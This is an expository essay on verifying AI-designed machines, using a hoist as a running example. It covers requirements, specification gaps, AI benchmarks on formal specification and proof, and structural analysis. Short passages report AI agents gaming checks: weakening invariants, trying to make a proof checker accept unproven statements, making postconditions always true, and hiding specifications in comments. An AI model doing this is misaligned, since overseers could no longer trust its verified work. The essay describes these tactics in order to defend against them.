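A control program can only read sensors and switch things on and off. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses a passenger lift to show the consequences. The customer wants the car to stop at the floor. The program can switch off the motor when a sensor detects the rising car 8.25 inches below the floor. The car then travels another 8 inches and stops a quarter of an inch short, which is close enough. If wear lets it travel 12 inches, it stops 3.75 inches too high, even though the program still meets its specification.

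Jackson separates three descriptions. The requirement R is the condition that the customer wants to hold in the world. The assumptions E are what is true of the world whatever the program does. The program's specification, here P, mentions only what the program can sense or control. The three fit together if

E, P ⊢ R

which means that R follows logically from E and P, with no further knowledge of the world. In general R does not follow from P alone. Jackson and the computer scientist Pamela Zave developed this into a framework in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997). Zave sums up its message by saying that, for requirements, the environment is "the only thing". When someone certifies a whole device, E becomes part of the world model W, and the specification S should express R.

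The framework also shows when no program can meet a requirement. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lifts cannot detect who got out. Similarly, without a fence or a sensor, no program can ensure that nobody stands under the hoist's load.

Jackson advises building descriptions only from terms that people can apply reliably, and warns against "flight" because it's unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight. Similarly, somebody has to specify whether the hoist's 200 kg includes the sling.

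### The Warsaw overrun

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) found that the aircraft had been serviceable.

An A320 slows down on the runway with wheel brakes, ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that destroy lift, and thrust reversers, which reverse the thrust of the engines. The spoilers and reversers should deploy fully only on the ground, but the aircraft had no sensor that detected this directly, so its logic inferred it from other measurements. The spoilers could extend if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which required a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both were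 turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers needed both shock absorbers compressed. The designers had in effect assumed that an aircraft that needs to brake on a runway will meet these conditions promptly.

The crew had heard warnings of wind shear and came in about 20 knots faster than normal, with a tailwind above the permitted limit. They banked to counter a crosswind, so the right landing gear touched first, 770 m along the 2,800 m runway. The wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight. The left gear registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. The pilots thought both were on the ground and tried to brake, but the spoilers and reversers stayed locked, and the crew could not override the lock. The wheel brakes took effect about four seconds after the left gear touched, but the runway was wet and the tyres were aquaplaning. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

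The commission attributed the accident to the crew's decisions, since they could still have aborted the landing. It added that the design of the braking systems and gaps in the operating manual had affected the crew's actions. The logic was therefore only one factor, but the accident is a clear case of P holding while E failed. The commission estimated that the aircraft needed about 310 m more runway to stop, and it had covered 755 m during the nine seconds. The report gives no calculation of where the aircraft would have stopped if the spoilers had extended at once.

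The commission asked Airbus to study an emergency override. An override would remove the dependence on E, but a crew could also use it by mistake in the air.

### Properties that nobody wrote down

An engineer who designs a hoist's arm gives it many properties without being asked, such as reasonable stiffness in every direction. But an AI system told to minimise weight has no reason to keep any property that takes extra metal unless the specification requires it.

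Suppose the specification covers only a load hanging straight down, and the arm is a solid bar of width b and height h. Its weight is proportional to bh and its strength against vertical bending to bh². The AI can double the height and cut the width to a quarter, which halves the weight and leaves the vertical strength unchanged. But the strength against a sideways push, proportional to hb², falls to 1/8, and the sideways stiffness, proportional to hb³, falls to 1/32. Any load that swings will push the arm sideways. The design passes every check without exploiting any error in the simulation. A capable AI may well know that loads swing and allow for it, but the certificate gives no assurance that it did.

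Programs have the same problem. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give the example of a requirement to sort a list, with a specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that specification. Likewise, a hoist that never moves always keeps its hook 20 mm from the end stop, so the specification must also require the hoist to lift things.

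Expert review doesn't reliably catch such gaps. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", although an empty result also satisfies it.

The risk grows if the AI can also edit the specification. According to *Specula* (2026), an agent rewarded for making a model match recorded behaviour may do so by weakening the model's invariants, the conditions that must always hold.

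### How well AI drafts specifications

The evidence on hazard analysis is thin. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report that language models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy when tested on real analyses by engineers and researchers. Comparing a model's output with an existing analysis can't reveal a hazard that both missed.

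Formal specifications of programs are easier to score, because researchers can run them on test cases. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 581 specification-writing tasks based on programming-contest problems. The test cases included inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's solutions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the tasks, and the other leading models did so for between 51% and 58%. The faulty specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones.

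On a different set of 300 problems, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AuXSpec*, found that Claude Opus 5 succeeded at the first attempt 57.7% of the time, while a much smaller model they had trained for the task reached 65.7%. Success meant passing test cases and a review by AI judges, which does not guarantee correctness. An expert found errors in 21 of the 300 problems' reference versions, even though these had passed the same kinds of check. Reviewers also examined 100 accepted outputs from the trained models and confirmed only 90. All the errors were in the part that defines which inputs are valid, where a specification records assumptions about the world.

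Real software is harder to specify than contest problems. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 bug reports and feature requests from real projects. The model resolved 85.0% of them without a formal specification and 95.1% when it was given a correct one. Writing its own specifications did not improve the model's results, and only 56% of those specifications passed an audit. Most of those that failed constrained only part of the required behaviour, like the specification that omitted sideways loads.

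An AI that can see the design may also copy the design's mistakes into the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models a requirement and a program that violated it, without mentioning the fault. GPT-5.5, with its reasoning mode off, wrote a faithful specification for 26% of 903 faulty programs. The true share may be higher, because the automatic method could not classify about a third of the cases. In 33 cases the faulty program passed verification, and in 27 of those the specification matched the program instead of the requirement. This is a good reason to settle the hoist's specification before the AI proposes an arm, or at least to hide the arm from whoever drafts the specification.

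All these measurements concern software, and newer models will probably do better. The measurements don't give an error rate for specifying a machine, where there are no contest inputs to expose a mistake.

### How well AI audits them

Asking another model whether a specification looks right is a weak check. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, an AI judge missed 26% of the failures found by running the specifications.

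Amster and colleagues improve on this by hiding the requirement from the model that reads the specification. That model translates the formal text into plain English, and a second model compares the translation with the requirement. For Dafny, a language for verified programs, the method caught 94.5% of the faulty specifications and wrongly disputed about 8% of the good ones. The researchers made many of the faults across their benchmark by mechanical edits, so natural mistakes may be harder to catch. When they used their strongest judge, the method was also only slightly better than a single, well-briefed model.

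If 10% of drafts were faulty and an audit with those rates checked them, about one in 150 approved specifications would still be faulty. This assumes the audit catches the drafter's mistakes as well as it catches any others, which is doubtful. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models that found their errors were substantially correlated.

Disagreement between models is more informative. In *FCP* (Shashank, 2026), two AI systems formalise each requirement without seeing the design or each other's work. If their versions differ, software finds a behaviour that one allows and the other forbids, and presents it to the person who made the request for a decision. On four hardware designs, trusting assertions written by AI led to certifying 23% of the requirements that the designs violated, while Shashank's method certified none of them. On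 ten programming tasks, the method certified 3 of 33 violations. All three came from one ambiguous phrase, which both formalising systems and all three models that wrote the code had interpreted the same way.

### Who can approve the translation

An example can show that a formal condition is wrong, but Shashank notes that no procedure can decide whether it means what the original sentence meant. Someone with the authority has to accept the formal version. Tan, who tried such a scheme on a wing spar analysis, asks for a recorded approval of a numbered version, with a statement of how much of the requirement it is meant to capture. The record shows who accepted the translation but doesn't prove that it is faithful. Research that Tan reviews finds that both experts and novices rely too much on automated output, so a signature on an AI's draft is worth little unless the signer has worked through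 cases.

Different people have authority over different parts. The hoist's buyer knows what it will lift and who will work nearby. An engineer can vouch for the assumption that the brake stops 200 kg within a given distance. Neither should decide alone how many injuries are tolerable, because the workers bear the risk. In practice, the people who write standards and the certifying body largely make that decision. Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA treats making such choices legitimate to the people they affect as an open problem, and suggests that a specification could limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. For the hoist, doing nothing might mean that workers haul up 200 kg with a rope, which would make even a fairly risky hoist look good by comparison.

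The AI that proposes the design can still help by finding awkward cases for people to decide. Suppose the hook slows down correctly and stays 20 mm from the end stop, but a wide load swings forward and hits the stop. The buyer would probably call that a failure, even though the lift satisfies the condition on the gap.

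## Proving that a program is safe

Once authorized people have approved a formal specification, a verifier can check the hoist against it. Engineers can check the control program more completely than any other part, because a program follows exact rules and a proof can cover every input that meets the proof's stated conditions.

### A braking distance that comes out 99 mm short

The hoist's program has to calculate how far the hook will travel once the brake is on. A hook moving at speed v and slowing at a steady rate a stops after a distance of v²/(2a). The program works in whole millimetres and assumes a is 1,000 mm/s², so at 500 mm/s the answer should be 250,000/2,000, or 125 mm.

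The program stores each number in 16 bits without a sign, so the largest it can hold is 65,535. If a result is larger, the program keeps only the remainder after division by 65,536. For 250,000 that remainder is 53,392, and dividing it by 2,000 gives 26 mm. A program meant to stop the hook 20 mm short of the end stop would then brake 46 mm from the stop instead of 145 mm, and the hook would hit it at nearly 400 mm/s.

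Every test up to 255 mm/s passes, because 255² is 65,025, which fits. From 256 mm/s upwards, every answer is at least 32 mm too short. A team that tested the hoist only at low speeds could run thousands of tests without finding the error. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) mention the Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded in 1996 even though its code had been tested extensively. Its guidance software had tried to store a number too large for 16 bits.

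To prove the routine correct, an engineer first writes a contract for it. The precondition P states what must be true when the routine starts, and the postcondition Q states what must be true when it finishes. The usual notation is

{P} C {Q}

which means that if P holds and the code C runs to completion, Q holds afterwards. For the braking routine, P might allow v to be any 16-bit number. Q should require the computed distance d to be at least the true one, or 2,000d ≥ v² in ordinary arithmetic, where numbers have no size limit.

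A tool then turns the code and the contract into a list of statements that must all be true if the program is correct. One of them is that v² is at most 65,535 for every v that P allows. This is false, and an automatic solver can find a counterexample such as v = 256, for which the program stores the square as 0 and computes a braking distance of 0.

The engineer can make the statement true by adding v ≤ 255 to the precondition. But then the proof must show that every call to the routine passes a speed of at most 255, and it fails at the call if the hoist runs at 500 mm/s. A better repair is to store the square in 32 bits, which can hold numbers up to 4,294,967,295. The largest possible square is 65,535², or 4,294,836,225. With the precondition v ≤ 500, the final distance still fits in 16 bits.

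The proof still fails because whole-number division drops the fraction. At 499 mm/s, the program returns 124 mm when the true distance is slightly over 124.5 mm. This half-millimetre error is small compared with a 20 mm gap, but it violates Q. Adding 1,999 to the square before dividing makes the division round up, and then the proof succeeds.

Trying to prove the programs correct would also have exposed the wrong ones in Worden's circle trial, though he doesn't report how many there were. A checker would reject even his own formula unless someone added the precondition that c is not zero.

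### Invariants

The braking routine has a single input, so a computer could try all 65,536 speeds. Testing every case isn't practical for a program that runs all day and whose next action depends on what it has already done. Proving such a program safe requires an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every pass through the program's loop preserves. The condition therefore holds after any number of passes.

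Suppose the program raises the hook's commanded speed v by 10 mm/s in each cycle as long as v is below 500 mm/s. The proof fails with the obvious invariant, v ≤ 500, because a speed of 495 satisfies it and the next cycle would raise the speed to 505. The program never reaches 495, because v starts at 0 and goes up in tens, but the invariant doesn't include that fact.

The engineer can strengthen the invariant to "v is at most 500 and a multiple of 10". This is true when v is 0. If v is a multiple of 10 below 500, it is at most 490, so the next value is at most 500 and again a multiple of 10. The braking routine's precondition therefore holds in every cycle.

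The hardest part of a proof is often finding an invariant strong enough to guarantee that, if it holds before a step of the program, it still holds afterward. There is no general method for finding one. AI is well suited to this task because a wrong guess only means it has to try again.

### A small checker

Small, trusted checkers of the kind that Tegmark and Omohundro rely on are already in wide use. Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker, has one called the kernel. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and presented the proof as roughly 17 million lines of Lean. No human could read that much, but the organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and announced a day later that it had full confidence in the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out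 that Lean has had bugs. Programmers have therefore written the kernel in several languages, since the same bug is unlikely to appear in every version.

Dafny relies instead on an automatic solver, as does Verus, which checks programs in Rust, a common language for systems software. The solver fills in many proof steps, which saves work, but the engineer has to trust a much larger program than Lean's kernel. The solver can also fail to prove a true statement. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes code he had proved seven years earlier in SPARK, a language for high-integrity software. The code was still correct, but a newer prover searched differently and no longer found the proof. Ochem, who works for the toolmaker AdaCore, gave the repair to an AI agent.

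Lean users can also choose to trust more than the kernel. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) required so much calculation that its proof uses the results of compiled code without a kernel check. The proof therefore also depends on Lean's compiler, a C compiler and an arithmetic library. If a library from an earlier build had been left in place, a false result could have entered the proof as an axiom. The researchers selected 744 batches, about 1% of the total, to recheck by a slower method that avoids the library, and completed 382 of them. A certificate for the hoist's program should specify how its proof was checked.

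An AI system may also look for ways around the checker. Bursuc and colleagues screened their models' answers for commands that tell the checker to accept a statement without proof, and for postconditions changed to something that is always true. They also prepared for a model to open a comment in one block of code and close it in another, which would have hidden the specification in between, but no model did this.

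The remedy is to let the AI edit only the proof. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), which concerns parts of a data-compression library, each agent could edit only one proof file. If an agent found a goal impossible to prove, it had to explain why and suggest one correction. A person then decided whether to change the specification.

### How well AI writes programs with proofs

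Bursuc and colleagues call the task "vericoding". The model receives a formal specification and must produce a program and a proof that the program meets it. In 2025 they tested nine models on thousands of such tasks, most of which a programmer could solve in under 100 lines. For most tasks, each model had five attempts and received the checker's error messages between attempts.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
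|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82% |
| Rust, checked with Verus | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 27% |

The models could usually write the program without much trouble but failed on the proof. Overflow is one reason Rust was harder than Dafny. Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit, whereas Verus requires a proof that each result fits in the machine's integers. A Dafny proof of the braking routine with unlimited integers would be valid, but it wouldn't cover the program running on the hoist's 16-bit processor. On tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, the nine models together solved 48% in Dafny and 5% in Rust.

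These figures somewhat overstate how often the models did what the tasks' creators wanted. When the researchers inspected a sample of the successes by hand, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations from another language.

DafnyBench tests whether a model can restore missing invariants and other hints in an existing program. The best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025. The benchmark doesn't fully test whether a model can repair a specification or build a proof inside a large codebase, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes.

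Specialised systems have since done much better in Lean. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* reports that the company's system scored 100% on Verina, a benchmark on which the nine models of 2025 together solved 25%. The conditions probably differed, so the gap doesn't measure progress exactly. On 100 verification tasks from real software, Aleph solved 94%, compared with 69% for a rival system, Aristotle, and 65% for Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro.

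Given these scores, small proof tasks no longer distinguish the best systems. *VeriBench* (2026) has models state the theorems as well as prove them, and finds that stating the right theorem is at least as much of a bottleneck as proving it. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, cites the same difficulty to explain why software is harder than mathematics, where the rules have been settled for centuries.

### The largest programs

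AI has also helped verify software that people use or could use. Milnes (2026), in *APAS-VERUS*, used it to write Rust versions of all 121 algorithm variants in a textbook, and verified them with Verus. Of these, 81 run in parallel, which usually makes programs harder to reason about. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had agents write and verify security software that runs without an operating system, as a hoist's controller might. The software included cryptography and TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic.

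*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) gives a rare estimate of the cost of verification, a few dollars per line of Rust on average, with wide variation between algorithms. Agents proved about 5,100 theorems about cryptographic code, in 125,000 lines of proof. If control code is no harder to verify, a 1,000-line program for the hoist would cost a few thousand dollars to verify, not counting pay for the people who write and review the specification.

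"Verified" can mean different things. The work on the compression library liblzma aimed at memory safety, meaning the code never reads or writes memory it shouldn't. This rules out a large class of security holes, but a memory-safe hoist program could still drive the hook into the end stop. *AI is rewriting the world's software. Who checks the math?* describes a stronger theorem about zlib, another compression library, which an AI agent converted from C to Lean. The theorem states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes returns the original, though it doesn't require compression to reduce the data's size. The 1,024³-byte limit is a precondition, like the hoist's limit of 500 mm/s.

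The largest of these proofs concerns libsignal, the library that implements the protocol of the encrypted messaging service Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google team's agents generated about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about the library. They proved, among other properties, that stealing the current keys doesn't expose earlier messages, and that the protocol can restore secrecy after such a theft. The proofs apply to the compiled machine code. The team also put two previously fixed bugs back into the code. In both cases, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the system proved that the altered version was insecure. This is good evidence that the specification was strict enough to exclude at least those two bugs.

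The work took four weeks. *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the earlier proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took twenty years, and that CompCert, a C compiler, took six. These figures are probably in person-years, so they can't be compared directly with four calendar weeks. The researchers spent most of their own effort on specifications, and concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

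The Signal proof covers one-to-one messaging but not group chats, the phone apps or the generation of keys, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*. The theorem about libsignal would therefore remain true even if someone added code to the app that copied messages before encryption. The proof also treats the basic cryptographic components as assumptions, according to Libnanews' *Signal*.

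### What a program proof leaves out

A proof's trusted base is everything that has to be right for the proof to hold in practice. It includes the proof checker, the specification and the description of the machine that runs the program. For the hoist, it also includes the sensors and the brake.

Engineers usually prove properties of source code, but the processor runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. A compiler bug could introduce an overflow into a braking routine whose source code is correct. Tools that translate the source code into Lean can also introduce errors. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) checks for translation errors by running the Rust program and its Lean translation on the same inputs and rejecting any program whose outputs differ. This check can miss errors that none of those inputs reveal.

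One way to close the gap is to prove the compiler correct. CompCert comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source requires. Once a compiler has such a proof, a project can use it for any number of programs. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents ported a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks, though they had an existing proof to follow.

The other way is to verify the machine code directly, as the Signal team did. About 5.3 million of the team's 6.5 million lines of proof connect the binary instructions to the specification. *SafeJIT* (2026) also reports long proofs, for an engine that translates programs into machine code while they run. The proofs cover two types of processor and take about 485,000 lines of Lean for 6,500 lines of C, or 75 to 1. The ratio was 45 to 1 before the developers added optimisations to make the engine faster.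 This increase is a reason to keep the hoist's program simple, even if it runs more slowly.

A proof about machine code needs a mathematical description of what each of the processor's instructions does. The Signal proof relies on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, one line for every 250 lines of proof. People need to review those lines carefully, because an error in them could make the proof describe a machine that doesn't exist.

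Researchers have also proved properties of processor designs. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* (2022) describes machine-checked security proofs for the instruction set of Morello, a prototype processor from the chip designer Arm. The proofs were worth the effort because a flaw in an instruction set affects every chip that follows it and may be impossible to fix after sale. The team also used its formal description of the instruction set to generate tests automatically. But a proof about the instruction set doesn't show that the circuits implement it correctly, or that a particular chip has no manufacturing defects.

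The contract for the braking routine requires the right distance but sets no deadline. At 500 mm/s, an answer that arrives 100 ms late adds 50 mm of travel, which is more than the whole 20 mm gap. Dafny can prove that a loop ends by showing that some quantity falls with every pass, but the loop may still take too long. To bound the delay, engineers need a model of how long each instruction takes on the actual processor. Memory caches and interruptions from other tasks make these times hard to model, so a simple processor that runs only the control program is much easier to certify. The Signal proof also leaves out side channels, which include attacks that infer secrets from how long a calculation takes.

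**Sensor values.** The invariant limits the speed that the program commands, but a heavy load might descend faster. If the program uses a measured speed instead, no invariant can limit the sensor's readings, so the program has to check each one and stop the hoist if the reading is above 500 mm/s. The proof can then cover every possible reading, but it can't show that a reading is correct. A sensor stuck at 100 mm/s passes the check, and the program calculates a braking distance of 5 mm however fast the load is moving. A second, independent sensor would expose many such faults, but it adds hardware, and the proof has to assume that the two sensors don't fail together.

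In the proof, v is a whole number with no unit. If a technician replaces the speed sensor with one that reports centimetres per second, a hook moving at 500 mm/s produces a reading of 50, and the program returns a braking distance of 2 mm. Every precondition holds, and the theorem is still true. Some programming languages can attach units to numbers and reject code that mixes them, which catches mistakes inside the program but not a wrong label on the sensor's output. To catch that, someone has to time the hook over a measured distance and compare its speed with the sensor's reading.

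## Showing that a structure or mechanical part is strong enough

A hoist with a proven control program will still drop its load if the arm breaks. Engineers can't rule that out by logic alone, because the strength of a piece of aluminium doesn't follow from exact rules. Instead, they calculate the stress in the part (the internal force per unit area) and require the metal's strength to exceed it by a set factor.

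### The arm by hand

In a solid rectangular arm fixed to a wall at one end, the stress is highest at the top and bottom surfaces next to the wall. Its value there is

σ = 6FL/(bh²)

where F is the load at the tip, L the length, b the width and h the height. A 200 kg load pulls with 1,962 newtons. In an arm 1,000 mm long, 25 mm wide and 60 mm high, it causes a stress of 131 megapascals (MPa). Suppose the alloy's yield strength, the stress at which it starts to bend permanently, is 240 MPa, and the specification requires a safety factor of at least 1.5. The factor is 240/131, or 1.83, so the arm passes.

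This assumes the load hangs still. If the worst jerk during a lift multiplies the pull by 1.25, the stress rises to 164 MPa and the same arm fails. The AI system might then propose an arm 65 mm high. An engineer could also allow for the workshop making the arm 1 mm too shallow and the formula understating the stress by 5%.

| Arm | What the model includes | Stress | Safety factor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
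| 25 × 60 mm | Still load | 131 MPa | 1.83 | Pass |
| 25 × 60 mm | Load with jerk | 164 MPa | 1.47 | Fail |
| 25 × 65 mm | Load with jerk, 1 mm shortfall in height, 5% model error | 151 MPa | 1.59 | Pass |

The first two rows describe the same piece of metal, and only the model differs. Whoever chose the factor of 1.5 therefore has to state whether it already allows for jerks. Otherwise one engineer will count them twice and another will leave them out.

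The formula also doesn't cover buckling, in which a part suddenly gives way sideways although the stress in it is low. A tall, thin arm tends to twist and swing out to one side. In theory this happens at a tip load of about

F = 4.01 √(EI · GJ) / L²

where EI is the arm's stiffness against sideways bending and GJ its stiffness against twisting. With ordinary values for aluminium, the 25 × 65 mm arm buckles at about 2,570 kg, so buckling is no concern. But the weight-saving change described earlier, with double the height and a quarter of the width, would make it a 6.25 × 130 mm arm. That arm buckles at about 91 kg, less than half the load it is supposed to lift.

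### Finite element analysis, step by step

If the AI's arm has a hole near the wall or a curved outline, no simple formula gives the stress everywhere in it. Engineers then use finite element analysis, which works as follows:

1. The software divides the arm into small pieces, called elements, which meet at shared points called nodes. Together they form the mesh.
2. It assumes that the movement of the metal inside each element follows a simple pattern, such as a straight line or a parabola, so that the movements of the nodes determine it.
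3. From each element's shape and the stiffness of the alloy, it calculates the forces needed to move the nodes. Adding these up for all the elements gives a large set of equations, Ku = f, in which u lists the unknown movements, f the loads and K the stiffnesses.
4. The analyst fixes the nodes at the wall and applies the load, and the computer solves for u.
5. The software calculates the stress from how far neighbouring nodes have moved relative to each other.

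The stresses are usually less accurate than the movements because the last step calculates them from small differences between movements. With the same mesh, the computed sag of the arm's tip can be almost exact while the computed stress at the edge of the hole is badly wrong.

AI agents can now set up such analyses, but they make mistakes. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) gives two typical examples: confusing a beam's span with its total length and applying a load in the wrong direction. To catch such mistakes, its framework draws the structure with its supports and loads, and starts the calculation only after a user has confirmed the drawing.

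### Mesh convergence

Analysts usually estimate the numerical error by repeating the calculation with smaller elements. In a wing-spar analysis by Tan, each refinement roughly halved the element size, and the calculated movement of the spar's tip rose from 20.8968 mm to 20.9006 mm and then 20.9025 mm. The second increase, 0.0019 mm, was half the first. If the increases keep halving, the remaining ones will total another 0.0019 mm, so the exact solution of the equations is about 20.904 mm. This method is called Richardson extrapolation.

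The stress at one corner of the same spar, where the model clamps it, rose from 255 MPa to 299 and then 340. The two increases, 44 and 41 MPa, are nearly equal, so there is no sign that the stress is approaching a limit. This is common at sharp inward corners and at the edges of perfectly rigid supports, where the equations may give an infinite stress. A finer mesh then only produces a larger number. Real corners are slightly rounded and real supports flex a little, so the actual stress is finite, but this model can't calculate it.

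The AI agents described in *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (2026) ran into this problem with an L-shaped bracket. The highest calculated stress was 1,651 MPa, at the edge of a support, while a hand calculation gave 480 MPa at the bend. A coarser mesh lowered the peak to 1,166 MPa but changed the deflection by less than 3%. Assuming a stiffer support lowered the peak to 799 MPa. Because the peak depended so heavily on the mesh and the assumed support, comparing it with the strength of the metal would not have reliably shown whether the bracket was strong enough.

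*CADEngBench* (2026), a test of AI-designed parts, uses the stress that 95% of the nodes don't exceed instead of the maximum, so that a single bad node has little influence on the score. This is reasonable for comparing designs, but a certificate can't leave out the most stressed 5% of the nodes, because cracks tend to start there.

A calculation can also converge on a wrong answer. Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, put five plausible one-line bugs into a correct program that calculates the electric field around a heart catheter. All five versions still converged as the mesh became finer. One treated a grounded boundary as insulating, and its result was only 0.2% off. The local AI model Qwen 3.8 wrote another program that never solved the equation, and it also converged, but on a value more than a million times too small. A mesh study only compares a program's results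 on different meshes, so all six programs would have passed.

### Error bounds that a computer can prove

Dovelos caught the six faulty programs with a separate checker, which neither trusts the solver nor runs it. The mathematics behind the checker goes back to a theorem that Prager and Synge published in 1947 for elastic structures. For the hoist's arm, it requires two approximate solutions. One is a bent shape that respects the fixed end at the wall. The other is a set of internal stresses that exactly balances the load. If τ₁ is the stress that the shape implies, τ₂ the balanced stress and τ the unknown exact solution, then

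‖τ₁ − τ‖² + ‖τ − τ₂‖² = ‖τ₁ − τ₂‖²

where ‖ ‖ measures the size of a stress field by its energy over the whole arm. The right-hand side contains only the two approximations, so a computer can calculate it without knowing τ. Neither approximation can be further from the truth than they are from each other.

The same reasoning gives lower and upper limits on how far the tip sags. If the 25 × 65 mm arm is assumed to bend into a parabola, the best parabola puts the tip 12.2 mm down under a static load, and the true sag can't be less. A better guess at the shape would raise this lower limit. The balanced stresses give an upper limit of 16.3 mm, which in this simple case is the exact answer of beam theory because only one pattern of bending balances the load.

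The checker that Dovelos introduced in *Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models* (2026) also accounts for the computer's rounding. It stores each number as a midpoint and a radius, which define a range certain to contain the exact value. The checker and the written specification come to about 1,000 lines of Python, excluding the arithmetic libraries. A faster version takes about a tenth as long as solving the problem, so a designer could attach a bound to each of thousands of AI-generated candidates, whereas engineers usually do a mesh study on one representative case.

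The method bounds overall quantities much more tightly than local ones. Dovelos bounded the electrical resistance of the whole catheter model to seven digits. For the electric field in two small regions, even a good mesh gave proven margins of about 0.3% and 7%, far wider than a mesh study's estimates. On a poor mesh, the proven range for the field next to the electrode was 3,306 to 8,027 volts per centimetre, and the true value was about 5,670. The mesh study on that mesh gave a narrow range that missed the true value. An analyst can tell from a wide proven range that the mesh is inadequate, but can't use it to show that a part is strong enough.

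Structural analysts have bounds of this kind too. Chamoin and Legoll (2021), in *A pedagogical review on a posteriori error estimation in Finite Element computations*, describe guaranteed bounds that can be fully computed and illustrate them on a three-dimensional elastic body. By solving another problem, an analyst can also bound the error in one chosen quantity, such as the average stress in a small region. But the review assumes that the mesh matches the body exactly and that the computer evaluates the integrals and solves the equations without error. A round hole meshed with straight-edged elements breaks the first assumption. *$H^2$-based equilibrated residual error estimates* (2026) derives a guaranteed bound on stress error, but only for flat shapes with straight sides. Dovelos's checker handles only electrical conduction in bodies with rotational symmetry and no curved outlines.

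Other work proves properties of the finite element model itself. *Constitutive-fibre mechanics* (2026) gives a certificate for a plate with a hole under a load of 538 newtons. The certificate, checked in exact arithmetic, covers every material law in a defined set that is consistent with tests on samples. However, the proof assumes the finite element equations, which nobody has independently reproduced. *A Rocq Formalization of Simplicial Lagrange Finite Elements* (2026) works at a more basic level, putting the definitions of a common family of elements into a form that a proof checker can read.

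An engineer could realistically prove a bound on how far the hoist's arm sags. Proving a useful bound on the stress at the edge of the hole would be a research project, so the engineer would rely on a mesh study and judgement there. Neither method would reveal that someone had entered the wrong load.

### Ranges instead of single values

The bounds above cover numerical error for fixed inputs, while interval methods handle uncertain inputs. If the pull on the 65 mm arm lies between 1,962 and 2,453 newtons and its height between 64 and 65 mm, the formula gives a stress between 111 and 144 MPa. This range is exact because each uncertain quantity appears only once in the formula.

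Finite element equations are harder, because the same stiffness appears in many places. Suppose the stiffness of the aluminium is uncertain by 5% either way but is the same throughout the arm. The stress from a given load doesn't depend on the stiffness, because stiffer metal bends less and the two effects cancel. A naive interval calculation treats each appearance of the stiffness as independent, as in the earlier example of x − x, so it gives a spurious uncertainty of about 10%.

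*Interval-based parameter identification for structural static problems* (2014) avoids this by separating the uncertain terms from the fixed ones, so that the same variable doesn't occur repeatedly. *New parameterized solution with application to bounding secondary variables* (2018) applies such a method to a 20-floor truss, bounding the force in one member when the stiffness of every member and all 20 loads are uncertain by 5% either way. The bounds hold only if the real values lie within the assumed ranges, which have to come from measurements.

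### Fatigue and scatter in the material

Metal can break at stresses well below its yield strength if the load is repeated enough times, because each cycle lengthens a small crack slightly. Engineers call this fatigue. They test samples at different stresses and count the cycles to failure, a number that usually falls steeply as the stress rises.

Suppose the hoist's arm would last ten million lifts without holes, and the life of its alloy falls with the fifth power of the stress. A small round hole in a wide plate under tension triples the stress at the hole's edge. If the AI puts such a hole close to the arm's top surface, the arm's life falls by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, to about 41,000 lifts, which is short of the 100,000 in the specification. A single test lift might not reveal the problem, because the metal at the edge of the hole yields a little and passes load to the metal around it.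 The same hole midway between the arm's top and bottom surfaces would do little harm, since the bending stress there is close to zero.

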